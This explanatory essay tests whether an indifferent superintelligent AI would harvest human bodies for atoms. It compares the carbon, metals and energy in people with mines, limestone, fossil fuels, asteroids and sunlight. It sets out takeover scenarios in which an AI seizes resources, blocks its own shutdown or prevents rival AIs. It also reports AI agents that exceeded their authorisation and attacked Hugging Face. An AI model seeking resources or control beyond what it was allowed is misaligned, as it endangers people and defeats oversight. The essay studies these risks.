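# How valuable biomass and human bodies are as raw material to an optimizer

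## The claim that humans are made of usable atoms

Many people who expect advanced artificial intelligence to destroy humanity think it would act out of indifference rather than malice. They argue that a machine far more capable than people, pursuing a goal that gives no weight to human survival, would take whatever matter and energy served that goal, including the matter and energy in human bodies. The best-known statement of the idea is a sentence by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an American writer on AI and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..."

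The claim that humans are made of usable atoms is partly about an AI's motives and partly about physics, which anyone can check. Human bodies, forests, coal seams, seawater and asteroids all hold known amounts of matter and energy, and it takes resources to break any of them down. Whether an AI would use people as raw material depends on how these sources compare, which the claim doesn't address.

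An *optimizer* is an agent that chooses whatever actions best advance its goal. In this debate, the optimizer is an AI far more capable than people. An *indifferent AI* is one whose goal gives no weight to whether humans live.

### Origin and later versions

Yudkowsky wrote the sentence for *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He had a draft by 31 August 2006, the date on its Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향* (2006). Later writers often misquote the line slightly, without changing its meaning. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has "made of atoms" in *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and another common version begins "The AI neither hates you nor loves you".

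Yudkowsky's sentence about usable atoms comes near the end of a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by courier and uses them to build molecular machines that copy themselves. He guessed that this might take a week, and said openly that he had made the scenario up. By the end, the AI can "repattern all matter in the solar system" to suit its goal, and Yudkowsky concludes that people die unless the AI specifically takes account of what the change does to them. In the original, then, the AI uses human bodies because it uses all matter, not because they are especially good material. The sentence is most plausible for an AI that can rearrange a whole solar system with almost no effort, since it has no need to rank its sources of atoms. It is harder to assess for an AI with a limited stock of machines, which must decide what to dig up first.

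Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had already popularised a thought experiment with the same moral, the paperclip maximizer, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the world into paperclips. In the Vice interview *Simulated Universe Thinker Nick Bostrom Hasn’t Stopped Believing*, he says that human bodies contain a lot of atoms that could be made into more paperclips. He also gives the AI a second motive, that people might switch it off.

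His book *Superintelligence* (2014) restates the point in two parts, that human bodies are useful material close at hand and that people need a good deal of other nearby material to stay alive. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, the danger is "habitat destruction". Within days or weeks, the AI covers the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, rocket launchers, and supercomputers with cooling towers, and people die because no room is left for them. The AI takes some brains apart, but only to copy out any information it can use, not for their atoms.

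By 2016 Yudkowsky was making the argument in economic terms. He wrote a list of statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied, and Caplan (2016) reprints the list with a reply to each. One item is that the paperclip maximizer has a use for a person's atoms, "so leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost". An opportunity cost is the value of the best thing one gives up by making a choice. Yudkowsky's 2016 claim is stronger than the 2008 sentence, because an AI that can use a person's atoms might still lose nothing by leaving them alone if it could get the same atoms more easily from a hillside. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", so the two did not disagree about indifference itself.

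Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that most likely the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" and wipes out humanity in the process. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they write that the AI would boil off the oceans to cool its computers and build the planet's matter into probes for other stars. They add that it would probably also surround the Sun with collectors, leaving little light for plants. They do not list human bodies among the resources it would use.

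### Why almost any goal calls for matter and energy

All these versions assume that the AI would seek resources whatever it was built to do. Doing anything in the physical world takes energy, and doing more of it takes more equipment, which has to be made from matter. Thinking takes both, because computers need materials and power. An AI built to make paperclips and an AI built to prove theorems would therefore need much the same resources. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that stood open until November 2026, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself more computers. Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the general pattern in which agents with different final goals tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

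The argument applies to open-ended goals, where more resources always bring a better result. It is much weaker for a goal an AI can finish, such as brewing one pot of coffee, though even then an AI might use extra resources to make sure the coffee gets brewed.

There is some evidence that existing AI systems seek resources because they might be useful later. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said that the agents had often acted for broad reasons of this kind, and that they had worked hard, for example, to get better internet access because it might be useful. The agents sought computer access on a small scale, so the episode is not evidence either way about whether a far more capable system would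 find a forest or a human body worth taking apart.

### Three readings of the sentence

People who repeat the sentence usually mean at least one of three things by it, and often all three at once:

- (a) An AI could use the matter in human bodies.
- (b) An AI would come out ahead by harvesting that matter, once it had paid the costs.
- (c) Harvesting is what would kill people.

Reading (a) is the literal meaning, and it is trivially true. Bodies consist mostly of oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, and a capable enough engineer can make something out of those. The same is true of gravel, air and all other matter, so it gives an AI no reason to prefer one material to another.

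Claim (b) adds only questions of how much there is to gain and how much it takes to get it. The familiar objection is that Earth is tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the planet intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and a critic may wonder why anything that could harvest the rest would bother with a thin layer of living things. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that the AI starts out on Earth and loses time by leaving the planet alone. Soares adds that the comparison with the Sun is the wrong one, since an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere (all living things). He thinks the relevant question is whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to harvest.

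That is a good first test, but it counts only energy. Harvesting also ties up machines that could be digging ore or making solar panels. Early on, when machines are scarce, an AI would assign them to the most productive work, so it would harvest living matter only if that beat every alternative. Later, when it has machines to spare, any harvest that yields more than it uses up is worth doing. So (b) could be false in the first year of such an expansion and true in the tenth. It could also be true of forests and false of people, since hunting down several billion scattered humans is a different job from clearing a forest and has a different yield. The answer may also depend on which material the AI lacks, since a human body contains far more carbon than copper.

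Reading (c) makes the sentence frightening, and it can be true only if (b) is. An AI indifferent to human lives has no reason to harvest people without a net gain, so if harvesting yields none, it will not be what kills them. But (b) does not imply (c), because even if harvesting would yield a large gain, people might die of cold or hunger first.

People are not safe just because (c) is false. Several people who make the case for AI risk describe ways an AI could kill everyone without harvesting their bodies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of rival views, quotes an example from *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy and colleagues. In it, AIs that need more energy first seize the electric grid, and civilisation breaks down. If that is not enough, they capture all the Sun's light, and the plants die. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares makes the same point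 about an AI that encloses the Sun, writing that "It doesn't need to consume your personal biomass to kill you". Bostrom's example of solar panels and cooling towers is similar. In each case, the AI takes something people need to live, regardless of what their bodies are worth as material.

So showing that human bodies make poor raw material answers (b), and therefore (c), but it doesn't show that an indifferent AI would let anyone live. Nor can we learn how valuable the atoms in people are from the fact that an AI could freeze the Earth. Public arguments about the sentence often miss this distinction, with one side making calculations about carbon and the other replying about the Sun.

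Two other motives fall outside all three readings. Bostrom's hypothetical AI might kill people to stop them from switching it off, and Soares thinks an AI would also want to prevent humanity from building a rival superintelligence. An AI could have either motive even if human bodies were useless as raw material.

### Terms for comparing resources

Testing (b) means comparing very different things, such as a forest, a copper mine and an hour of sunshine. Geologists, economists and engineers already have terms for most of the distinctions involved.

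A *stock*, such as savings, can be used up once, while a *flow*, such as a wage, keeps arriving. They have different units, so we compare them by dividing the stock by the flow, which gives a length of time. Savings of $6,000 equal ten weeks of a $600 weekly wage. In the same way, the energy in a forest's wood equals some number of days of the sunlight that falls on the same ground. An AI that burns the forest gets that energy once. If it covers the ground with solar panels instead, it gets a share of the sunlight for as long as the panels last.

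A *reserve* is the amount of a material that miners can extract profitably today, while a *resource* is the larger amount that geologists think someone could extract in future. The boundary between them shifts with prices and mining techniques, and it could shift a long way for an AI that is much better than people at mining. Figures for today's reserves therefore understate how much material would be available to such an AI.

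*Ore grade* is the share of a material that consists of the element someone wants. At a grade of 1%, a miner has to process 100 tonnes of rock to get one tonne of metal, and at 0.1% it takes 1,000 tonnes. Grade always refers to a particular element. Living things, for example, are a rich source of carbon but a very poor source of iron.

*Net gain* is what a harvest yields minus the energy, equipment and time it uses. A driver who crosses town to save $2 on petrol, and burns $3 of petrol on the way, has a net gain of minus $1 and loses half an hour. The trip isn't worth making even though the petrol is cheaper, and (b) could fail for the same reason even though every body contains energy.

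Three units are enough for most of the comparisons.

*Biomass*, the matter of living organisms, is usually measured by the carbon it contains. Organisms vary widely in water content, which distorts comparisons by wet weight, whereas carbon makes up around half of the dry matter in most of them. Global totals are given in *gigatonnes of carbon* (Gt C), or billions of tonnes. One gigatonne of carbon as solid graphite would fill a cube about three quarters of a kilometre on each side, and humanity releases roughly ten gigatonnes a year by burning fossil fuels. The same unit can be used for carbon in air, sea and rock, so the carbon in a forest can be compared with the carbon in a limestone cliff.

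A *joule* is a unit of energy, about the amount needed to lift a small apple one metre. Most of the amounts that matter are large enough to measure in megajoules, or millions of joules. A small chocolate bar contains about one megajoule of food energy.

A *watt* is a rate of energy use or supply equal to one joule per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.6 megajoules, or a little over 2,000 of the kilocalories on food labels. At that rate, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, the figure that If Anyone Builds It gives for keeping everyone alive. A large nuclear reactor delivers about one gigawatt, so humanity's use of food energy alone equals the output of some 800 reactors.

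## The matter in living things compared with mines, rock, sea and asteroids

### Human bodies compared with mines

Oxygen, carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, calcium and phosphorus make up 99% of the weight of a human body, according to *Humans* (Folke, Hattle and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people depend on the chemistry of the living world. Much of the oxygen and hydrogen is in water, which makes up 50–60% of an adult's weight. The water in everyone alive would fill about a quarter of a cubic kilometre, and the ocean holds more than a billion. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, and calcium makes up 40% of limestone. The case for harvesting people therefore has to rest on carbon, phosphorus, or the metals that bodies contain in small amounts.

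Physiologists use a "reference man", an imaginary adult who weighs 70 kg, to describe the typical body. According to KnowledgeDoor's *Element Abundances in the Human Body*, which draws on two standard handbooks, this body contains 16 kg of carbon, 780 grams of phosphorus, 4.2 grams of iron and 72 milligrams of copper (roughly the weight of three grains of rice).

Sources differ a little on these amounts. *The quintessence of metallomics*, a review of metals in biology, lists carbon as 18.5% of body weight rather than the 23% that 16 kg implies. Body fat explains part of the difference, because fat is mostly carbon and muscle is mostly water. *Soil elemental changes during human decomposition*, a study of what dead bodies add to the ground, lists about 4 grams of iron and 100 milligrams of copper in a body. Differences this small don't affect any of the comparisons below.

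Real people weigh less on average than the reference man. *The weight of nations* (Walpole, Prieto-Merino and colleagues, 2012) used national surveys of height and body mass index to estimate that the average adult weighed 62 kg in 2005. The most recent estimate of humanity's total weight, including children, is about 420 million tonnes, up from around 50 million in 1850 (Greenspoon and colleagues, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, 2025, as reported by Daily Maverick, 2025). The same research group had earlier estimated 390 million, according to Scientific American. Divided among 8.3 billion people, 420 million tonnes is about 51 kg each.

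Humanity weighs as much as six billion reference men, so multiplying the amount of each element in one such body by six billion gives the total in humanity. We can compare those totals with the figures the US Geological Survey publishes each year for every major mineral. Tuck (2026), in *Iron Ore*, estimates that miners dug up ore containing 1.6 billion tonnes of iron in 2025, and that reserves contain another 87 billion. For copper, Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, gives 23 million tonnes of production and 980 million tonnes of reserves.

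The mining industry counts phosphorus as phosphate rock. *Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski, 2026) puts annual production at 250 million tonnes and reserves at 73 billion. The rock that miners sell is about 13% phosphorus, so a year's production contains roughly 30 million tonnes of the element. For carbon, the closest thing to a mining figure is the roughly ten billion tonnes that people burn each year as coal, oil and gas. Fossil fuel reserves contain around 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon.

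| Element | In one 70 kg body | In all people | World output per year | Time industry takes to match all people | All people compared with reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 4.2 g | 25,000 tonnes | 1.6 billion tonnes | 8 minutes | 1 part in 3.5 million |
| Copper | 72 mg | 430 tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 10 minutes | 1 part in 2.3 million |
| Carbon | 16 kg | 96 million tonnes | 10 billion tonnes | 3.5 days | 1 part in 10,000 |
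| Phosphorus | 780 g | 4.7 million tonnes | 30 million tonnes | 2 months | 1 part in 2,000 |

The carbon figure is at the high end. If bodies are 15% carbon, a common rule of thumb for animals, people burn as much carbon in fossil fuels in a little over two days as all human bodies contain.

Human bodies are a much worse source of metals than ordinary rock. Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust and 0.006% of a person, so an AI would get some 800 times more iron from rock than from the same weight of people. To collect one tonne of copper, it would have to process about 14 million reference men, or nearly a million tonnes of bodies, while copper miners process around 200 tonnes of rock.

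Phosphorus is the best case for harvesting bodies. A human body is about 1.1% phosphorus, nine times the average for the crust, and all human bodies together hold about two months of world production, which is a meaningful amount. But phosphate rock is more than ten times richer in phosphorus than a body, and Jasinski puts world resources of the rock at more than 300 billion tonnes and sees no imminent shortage. Most of what miners produce also goes into fertiliser. An AI indifferent to feeding people could divert that supply to its own uses, which would give it more phosphorus than industry now uses for everything else.

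Prices give a rough idea of how much effort an AI could save by harvesting people for raw material. A mineral's price reflects the labour, machinery and energy needed to extract it, so the price of the elements in a person is about the most an AI could spend on extracting them before it would do better to mine. At 2025 prices, the copper in all 8.3 billion people is worth about $4.6 million, and ore containing as much iron as their bodies do would cost about $4 million, or about a twentieth of a cent per person for each metal. Phosphate rock to match their phosphorus would cost about $3.6 billion, or 43 cents per person. Coal to match their carbon, at roughly $100 a tonne, would cost less than $2 per person. An AI's costs would differ from today's, but harvesting people would take less effort than mining only if the AI became far better at catching and processing people than at mining, and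 it is hard to see why it would.

### The census of living things

The people in the table are a tiny part of the living world. The standard estimate of total biomass is about 550 Gt C, from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which combined hundreds of earlier studies into a census of every major group of organisms.

They used different methods for different organisms. For plants they could use the forest reports that governments send to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and satellite measurements of tree height and density, which researchers convert to carbon using the weights of trees measured on the ground. For microbes in the sea they multiplied the number of cells per litre at each depth by the volume of water at that depth, and then by the carbon in a typical cell. Where they could, they estimated a group's carbon in independent ways and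 checked whether the results agreed.

Each group also has an uncertainty factor. For animals, the best estimate is 2 Gt C and the factor is 5, so the true figure probably lies between 0.4 Gt C (2 divided by 5) and 10 Gt C (2 times 5). This range is meant to be roughly a 95% confidence interval. In the table, archaea are single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life, and protists are mostly single-celled organisms such as amoebas and many algae.

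| Group | Carbon (Gt C) | Uncertainty factor | Probable range (Gt C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2 | 375–540 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10 | 7–700 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3 | 4–36 |
| Archaea | 7 | 13 | 0.5–90 |
| Protists | 4 | 4 | 1–16 |
| Animals | 2 | 5 | 0.4–10 |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20 | 0.01–4 |
| All life | 550 | 1.7 | 320–940 |

Humans account for about 0.06 Gt C of the 2 Gt C in animals, roughly as much as the world's termites or a single species of Antarctic krill, at about 0.05 Gt C each. Livestock account for 0.1 Gt C and fish for 0.7 Gt C. People make up about 0.01% of living matter, and Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life* estimates that it would take about 70 trillion people to equal the rest. An AI that harvested every plant and animal except humans would give up about one part in nine thousand of the carbon, and would avoid harvesting the only species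 that could organise resistance.

About 70% of plant carbon is in stems and trunks, which are mostly wood. Land organisms contain about 470 Gt C and sea creatures only about 6, though the ocean covers 71% of the planet. Roots hold about 130 Gt C of the land total, and a harvester would have to dig for them. About 90% of bacteria live deep underground, in aquifers and beneath the sea floor, where Bar-On and colleagues say data are especially scarce. To reach them, an AI would have to mine enormous amounts of rock. The practical harvest is therefore the 320 Gt C or so above ground, nearly all of it plants.

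Later work has revised parts of the census but not the overall picture. Late in 2018 the Deep Carbon Observatory, an international research programme, put life deep underground at 15 to 23 Gt C, several times less than Bar-On and colleagues had estimated, which would lower the total to around 500 Gt C. In the 2025 study of mammals, Greenspoon and colleagues found that humans and domesticated mammals together weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, close to what the 2018 figures imply. They put wild mammals at about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute in Israel, where the work was done. Ron Milo's laboratory there produced both the census and the mammal study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. The plant figure, which matters most for a harvest, does rest on several independent sources.

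### Carbon in air, soil, sea and rock

The most serious case for harvesting living things is for their carbon, and Robert Freitas, an American nanotechnology researcher, has made it most fully. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he examined what would happen if tiny self-copying robots began to consume the living world, a process he called *ecophagy* and which is popularly known as "gray goo". He assumed the robots would consist mainly of diamond-like carbon. He pointed out that living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust averages 0.032%. To such robots, he wrote, biomass would be "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy".

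Freitas also listed the planet's other stores of carbon, a useful starting point that needs some correction. His figure for the biosphere, 1,100 Gt C, is twice that of the 2018 census and outside its probable range. His figure for the air, 520 Gt C, is probably too low because he seems to have treated carbon dioxide's concentration by volume as a concentration by weight, and a molecule of carbon dioxide weighs about one and a half times as much as the average molecule of air. After correcting for this and accounting for the carbon dioxide people have released since 2000, the air contains about 900 Gt C.

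The table leaves out methane hydrates, an icy mixture of gas and water beneath the sea floor, because Freitas's estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 Gt C is several times higher than most recent ones. His list omits soil, which contains about 3,000 Gt C, including permanently frozen ground. The range for fossil resources runs from recent tallies of coal, oil and gas to Freitas's upper figure for all the world's coal, including undiscovered coal.

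| Store of carbon | Amount (Gt C) | Compared with all living things | Carbon by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 0.06–0.1 | 1 part in 5,500–9,000 | 15–23% |
| All living things | 550 | 1 | about 23% |
| Air | 900 | 1.6 times | 0.02% |
| Fossil fuel reserves | 1,000 | 2 times | mostly 60–90% |
| Soil and frozen ground | 3,000 | 5 times | a few per cent |
| Fossil fuel resources | 7,500–20,000 | 14–36 times | mostly 60–90% |
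| Seawater (dissolved) | 38,000 | 70 times | 0.003% |
| Carbonate rock | 10 million or more | 18,000 times or more | up to 12% |

Carbonate rock, mostly limestone, outweighs everything else in the table by a factor of hundreds. Freitas got his figure of 10 million Gt C by applying an average carbon concentration of 320 parts per million to the whole crust. Geologists who add up the carbon in sedimentary rocks usually get several times more.

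Carbon is spread unevenly through the Earth's crust, so the crust's average of 0.032% is a misleading figure to compare with living matter. Limestone is about 12% carbon, since carbon accounts for 12 of every 100 units of weight in calcium carbonate, while granite contains almost none. Copper makes up about 0.006% of the crust, too little to mine from average rock, so miners dig where hot water concentrated it long ago. An AI looking for carbon would also go to the richest deposits it could reach, so the 23% carbon in an organism should be compared with the 12% in limestone and the 60–90% in coal.

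Living matter is also spread thinly over the land. Life on land contains 470 Gt C, an average of about 3 kg per square metre, which is as much carbon as a layer of limestone one centimetre thick. A dense tropical forest contains several times more than the average, equal to a few centimetres of limestone. Carbonate rock lies at or near the surface over about 15% of the ice-free land. An AI could get as much carbon as all life on land contains by removing the top seven or eight centimetres of that rock, and quarries are commonly tens of metres deep.

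Two parts of Freitas's argument still hold, and the first is about energy. The carbon in limestone has already combined with oxygen, so an AI must spend energy to free it, whereas it can burn wood to release energy. It can also burn coal, which is far more abundant, so on energy grounds living matter is better than limestone but not better than coal.

Access also affects how useful biomass is. Freitas was describing microscopic robots scattered by the wind, with no quarries, drills or trucks. For a robot that lands on a leaf, the leaf is the nearest carbon, and a coal seam 200 metres down is out of reach. Even then, the soil under the plant typically contains several times as much carbon as the plant does, although at a much lower concentration. Air is also within reach everywhere, and plants get their carbon from it despite its very low concentration, but this takes a great deal of sunlight.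 So biomass is a good carbon ore for very small machines on the surface and a mediocre one for machines that can dig.

Carbon matters this much only if the machines are made largely of carbon. Freitas noted that designers could use aluminium or titanium compounds instead, and he thought such machines would be less of a direct threat to living things. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust but less than one part per million of a human body.

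### What people have already dug up

Anything that digs would also find a large supply of material that people have already extracted. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimated that everything solid that people have made and still use, including buildings, roads, machines and packaging, weighs about 1,100 billion tonnes. They estimated the same dry weight for all living things, and calculated that human-made mass overtook living mass in 2020, give or take six years. This study also came from Milo's laboratory, and it used the 2018 census for the weight of living things. People were adding about 30 billion tonnes a year, which is roughly the weight of the entire human population every five days.

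Concrete and loose gravel make up more than four fifths of this mass, and to an AI they would be little better than rock. The metals would be more useful. Elhacham and colleagues counted about 39 billion tonnes of them, or nearly five tonnes for each person alive, while the average person's body contains about three grams of iron.

Miners had produced about 600 million tonnes of copper by 2015, according to Flanagan, or about 72 kg for each person now alive. The reference man contains 72 milligrams, a millionth as much. Some of the mined copper is in landfills or at the bottom of the sea, but much of it is still in wires, pipes and motors.

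This metal is also in a better form than ore because smelters have already separated it from oxygen, sulphur and waste rock, a step that uses much of the energy in metal production. People already take advantage of this, and scrap supplied about 30% of the copper that the United States used in 2025. The metal is also close to roads and power lines. An AI that wanted iron or copper quickly would have good reason to take apart cars, bridges and power grids before it opened a new mine, and very little reason to take apart human bodies.

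If an optimizer took a city's power cables for scrap, the city would lose its water supply and refrigerated food, and many people there would die.

### Asteroids

Once an AI can work in space, asteroids are the obvious alternative to the Earth's surface as a source of material. Some are rich in carbon. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back samples from the asteroid Bennu in September 2023, and *Asteroid (101955) Bennu in the laboratory* (Lauretta, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were 4.5–4.7% carbon by weight. Samples that the Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 brought back from the asteroid Ryugu in 2020 contain roughly 4%. Both sets of samples are much richer in carbon than average crust, but poorer than limestone and far poorer than coal or wood.

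Bennu and Ryugu are two of the easiest asteroids to reach, because their orbits bring them close to the Earth's, but they are small. Bennu weighs about 73 million tonnes and Ryugu about 450 million. At these concentrations they contain about 3 million and 20 million tonnes of carbon, which together is less than half as much as the human population contains. An AI could get far more carbon from any large coalfield than from either people or these asteroids. A single mine can produce tens of millions of tonnes of coal a year.

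Ceres, the largest asteroid, is about 940 km across and weighs about 940 million billion tonnes. From measurements that NASA's Dawn spacecraft made in orbit, Marchi, Raponi and colleagues (2019), in *An aqueously altered carbon-rich Ceres*, inferred that material near the surface could be up to 20% carbon by weight. Nobody has sampled the interior, but if Ceres as a whole were only 1% carbon, it would contain around 9 million Gt C, some 17,000 times as much as all living things on Earth.

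The main asteroid belt weighs about two and a half times as much as Ceres, or about 3% as much as the Moon. The Earth's crust alone weighs about ten times as much as the whole belt. An AI on Earth would run short of places to put machines, or of ways to power and cool them, long before it ran short of rock.

An AI building something large in space would save a great deal of energy by using asteroids, because their matter is already there. Getting one kilogram from the ground to Earth's escape velocity takes at least 63 megajoules, more than the energy in a kilogram of petrol, and rockets use far more because they have to lift their own fuel. Leaving a small asteroid takes very little energy. Bennu's gravity is so weak that a person could jump off it. The engine burn that sent OSIRIS-REx home from Bennu changed its speed by about 266 metres per second, which takes only about 0.035 megajoules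 per kilogram, less than a thousandth of the energy needed to leave Earth.

Asteroid material loses this advantage if it is to be used on Earth. The capsule carrying the Bennu samples hit the atmosphere at about 12 km per second and had to shed more than 70 megajoules of energy per kilogram to land. An AI that wanted carbon on Earth's surface would find it easier to dig it up here.

Asteroids are also slow to reach. OSIRIS-REx took seven years and about $1.2 billion to bring back 121.6 grams. Hayabusa2 took six years to bring back 5.4 grams, and its predecessor Hayabusa returned less than a milligram in 2010. These scientific missions aimed for small, clean samples, so their price per gram is almost useless for estimating the cost of industrial mining. Their travel times are more informative, because they depend on orbits as well as engineering. Dawn took seven and a half years to reach Ceres,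 including more than a year orbiting the asteroid Vesta. The most fuel-efficient direct path between Ceres and Earth takes about 15 months each way. An AI could make the trip faster by using more energy, but it would first have to build the rockets and mining machines from material closer to hand.

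## The energy in living things compared with sunlight and fuels

Living things might be valuable both as fuel and as a source of carbon. Soares relies on their value as fuel when he argues that an AI would harvest the biosphere as well as the Sun. Unlike the carbon in limestone, the carbon in wood, fat and muscle is *reduced carbon*, which can combine with oxygen and release energy.

An *exajoule* (EJ) is a trillion megajoules. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), people used a little over 600 EJ from all sources in 2025, or about 1.6 EJ a day, and 86% of it came from fossil fuels.

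### The energy in a human body

The most detailed figures for the energy in a human body come from research on cannibalism. In *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* (2017), the archaeologist James Cole added up the fat and protein in every part of the body to find out whether prehistoric people ate one another mainly for food. He used published chemical analyses of four men and counted 9 kilocalories per gram of fat and 4 per gram of protein. A 66 kg man contained about 144,000 kilocalories (600 MJ), roughly what 18 litres of petrol release when burned. Fatty tissue made up 13% of the man's weight and held 35% of the energy.

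Four men are a small sample. The total also leaves out carbohydrate, but a body stores so little that including it would add only a per cent or two. A furnace would get perhaps a tenth more energy from a body than Cole's figure implies, because burning would release the part of protein's energy that people excrete as urea. His values for young children need more caution because they seem to contain an arithmetic error. By his method, a child who weighs 30% as much as an adult should hold about 43,000 kilocalories, but his table lists 33,000, which is 30% of his figure for an adolescent.

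Cole's figure for a man is 9.1 MJ per kilogram. If everyone matched that, humanity's 420 million tonnes would hold 3.8 EJ. A second estimate uses the carbon in human bodies. Dry wood releases about 19 MJ per kilogram and is half carbon, so it releases about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and most living matter is close to that. The 0.06 Gt of carbon in human bodies would then hold 2.3 EJ. A fair middle figure is 3 EJ, the amount of energy the world uses in a little under two days.

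The Sun delivers that much energy far faster. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, according to Clamons, in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*. Over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that comes to 173 million gigawatts, or 3 EJ every 17 seconds. The atmosphere absorbs or reflects roughly half of it, so the ground receives 3 EJ about every 35 seconds.

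Cole concluded that people were poor prey. The muscle on one man would feed a group of 25 men for about half a day, while a mammoth's would feed them for 60 days, and the man was as clever as his hunters. Cole therefore thought that prehistoric cannibals probably had social motives. An optimizer choosing its fuel would face much the same comparison between human bodies and coal.

### Why living people cannot serve as batteries

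In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, machines keep people alive in pods and draw power from their bodies. The idea sometimes turns up in discussions of AI risk. Caruso, who had read something similar in writing on AI safety, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how an AI might use humans as an energy source within known physics. One person suggested the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions cells use to extract energy from food. Another replied that the idea of using humans for energy came from the film and made very little sense as physics.

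The second reply is right. The Krebs cycle releases energy that was already in the food, so whoever runs the pods has to supply that energy first. A body gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of it from food, which has to supply about 8.4 MJ a day (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015, *Human domination of the biosphere*). In practice people need to eat a little more than that, because they don't digest everything they eat.

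Most of the output is also low-temperature heat, which is nearly useless for generating electricity. Skin is at about 33 °C, and a room is at about 20 °C. No heat engine working between those temperatures can turn more than about 4% of the heat into electricity, so 100 watts of body heat would yield at most about 4 watts. Burning the same food in a power station would yield about 40 watts.

Muscles are a better source of usable energy than body heat. Someone on a pedal generator turns roughly a quarter of the energy in the extra food they eat into work. A power station is still more efficient, and the person also needs food when they aren't pedaling.

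Human bodies compare even less favorably as an energy source if the AI has to grow their food. Casey Handmer, who reviewed Clamons's article, estimates that the best plants under the best conditions store about 1% of the energy in all the light that falls on them. Modern solar panels convert about 20% to electricity. From 1,000 joules of sunlight, a panel makes 200 joules of electricity. A crop stores 10 joules at most, and a person who eats all of it gives off 10 joules of heat, from which an ideal engine could recover about 0.4. The panel therefore supplies about 500 times as much usable energy.

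The film tries to get round this by having the machines feed the dead to the living, because people have blotted out the sky and left the machines no sunlight. But the average body holds about 465 MJ, enough to feed one person for 55 days. A population living only on its own members would have to eat about one in 55 of them every day, and would shrink by half every five or six weeks even if nothing were wasted. In the film, the machines also have "a form of fusion", so they wouldn't need the people.

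None of this counts against Soares's argument, which is about burning living matter once. That would release energy that the AI hadn't supplied, because plants had collected it from sunlight.

### The energy in all living things

The calculation for the whole biosphere has only two steps:

- 550 Gt C is 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon.
- At 38 MJ per kilogram, that carbon would release 2.1 × 10²² joules, or 21,000 EJ.

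Schramski and colleagues used 35 MJ per kilogram of carbon and got 19,200 EJ. The choice between 35 and 38 matters much less than the uncertainty in the amount of biomass. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that their total could be off by a factor of 1.7 either way, which puts the energy between 12,000 and 36,000 EJ. Counting only the biomass above ground, which can be harvested without digging, gives about 12,000 EJ.

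The 21,000 EJ in the biosphere would run the world for 35 years at 2025 rates of use. The Earth receives the same amount of energy from the Sun in less than three days. Every day, 15,000 EJ of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, so the biosphere holds 1.4 days' worth. If only half of that sunlight gets to the ground, the biosphere holds 2.8 days' worth. Rogner, Aguilera and colleagues estimate in *Energy Resources and Potentials* that 3.9 million EJ reach the surface each year, which would make it two days' worth.

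All living things together, including forests centuries old, hold only about as much energy as two days of sunlight at the Earth's surface, because plants store very little of the light that reaches them. New plant growth captures about 2,200 EJ a year, by Rogner and colleagues' estimate, or one part in 1,800 of the sunlight at the surface. Living things hold nine or ten years' worth of that growth, and nine and a half years divided by 1,800 is about two days.

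Clamons estimates that living things and solar panels together use about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at the surface. This is about ten times higher than the figure of one part in 1,800 because he counts all the light that leaves and plankton absorb for photosynthesis. He assumes that about a tenth of that energy ends up in new tissue, which gives 0.05%, close to one part in 1,800.

Freitas calculated that burning all of Earth's biomass would use about 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. With the smaller modern figure for biomass, it would use less than 0.2%.

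### Soares's tenfold figure

Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, but said he hadn't done the calculation for years.

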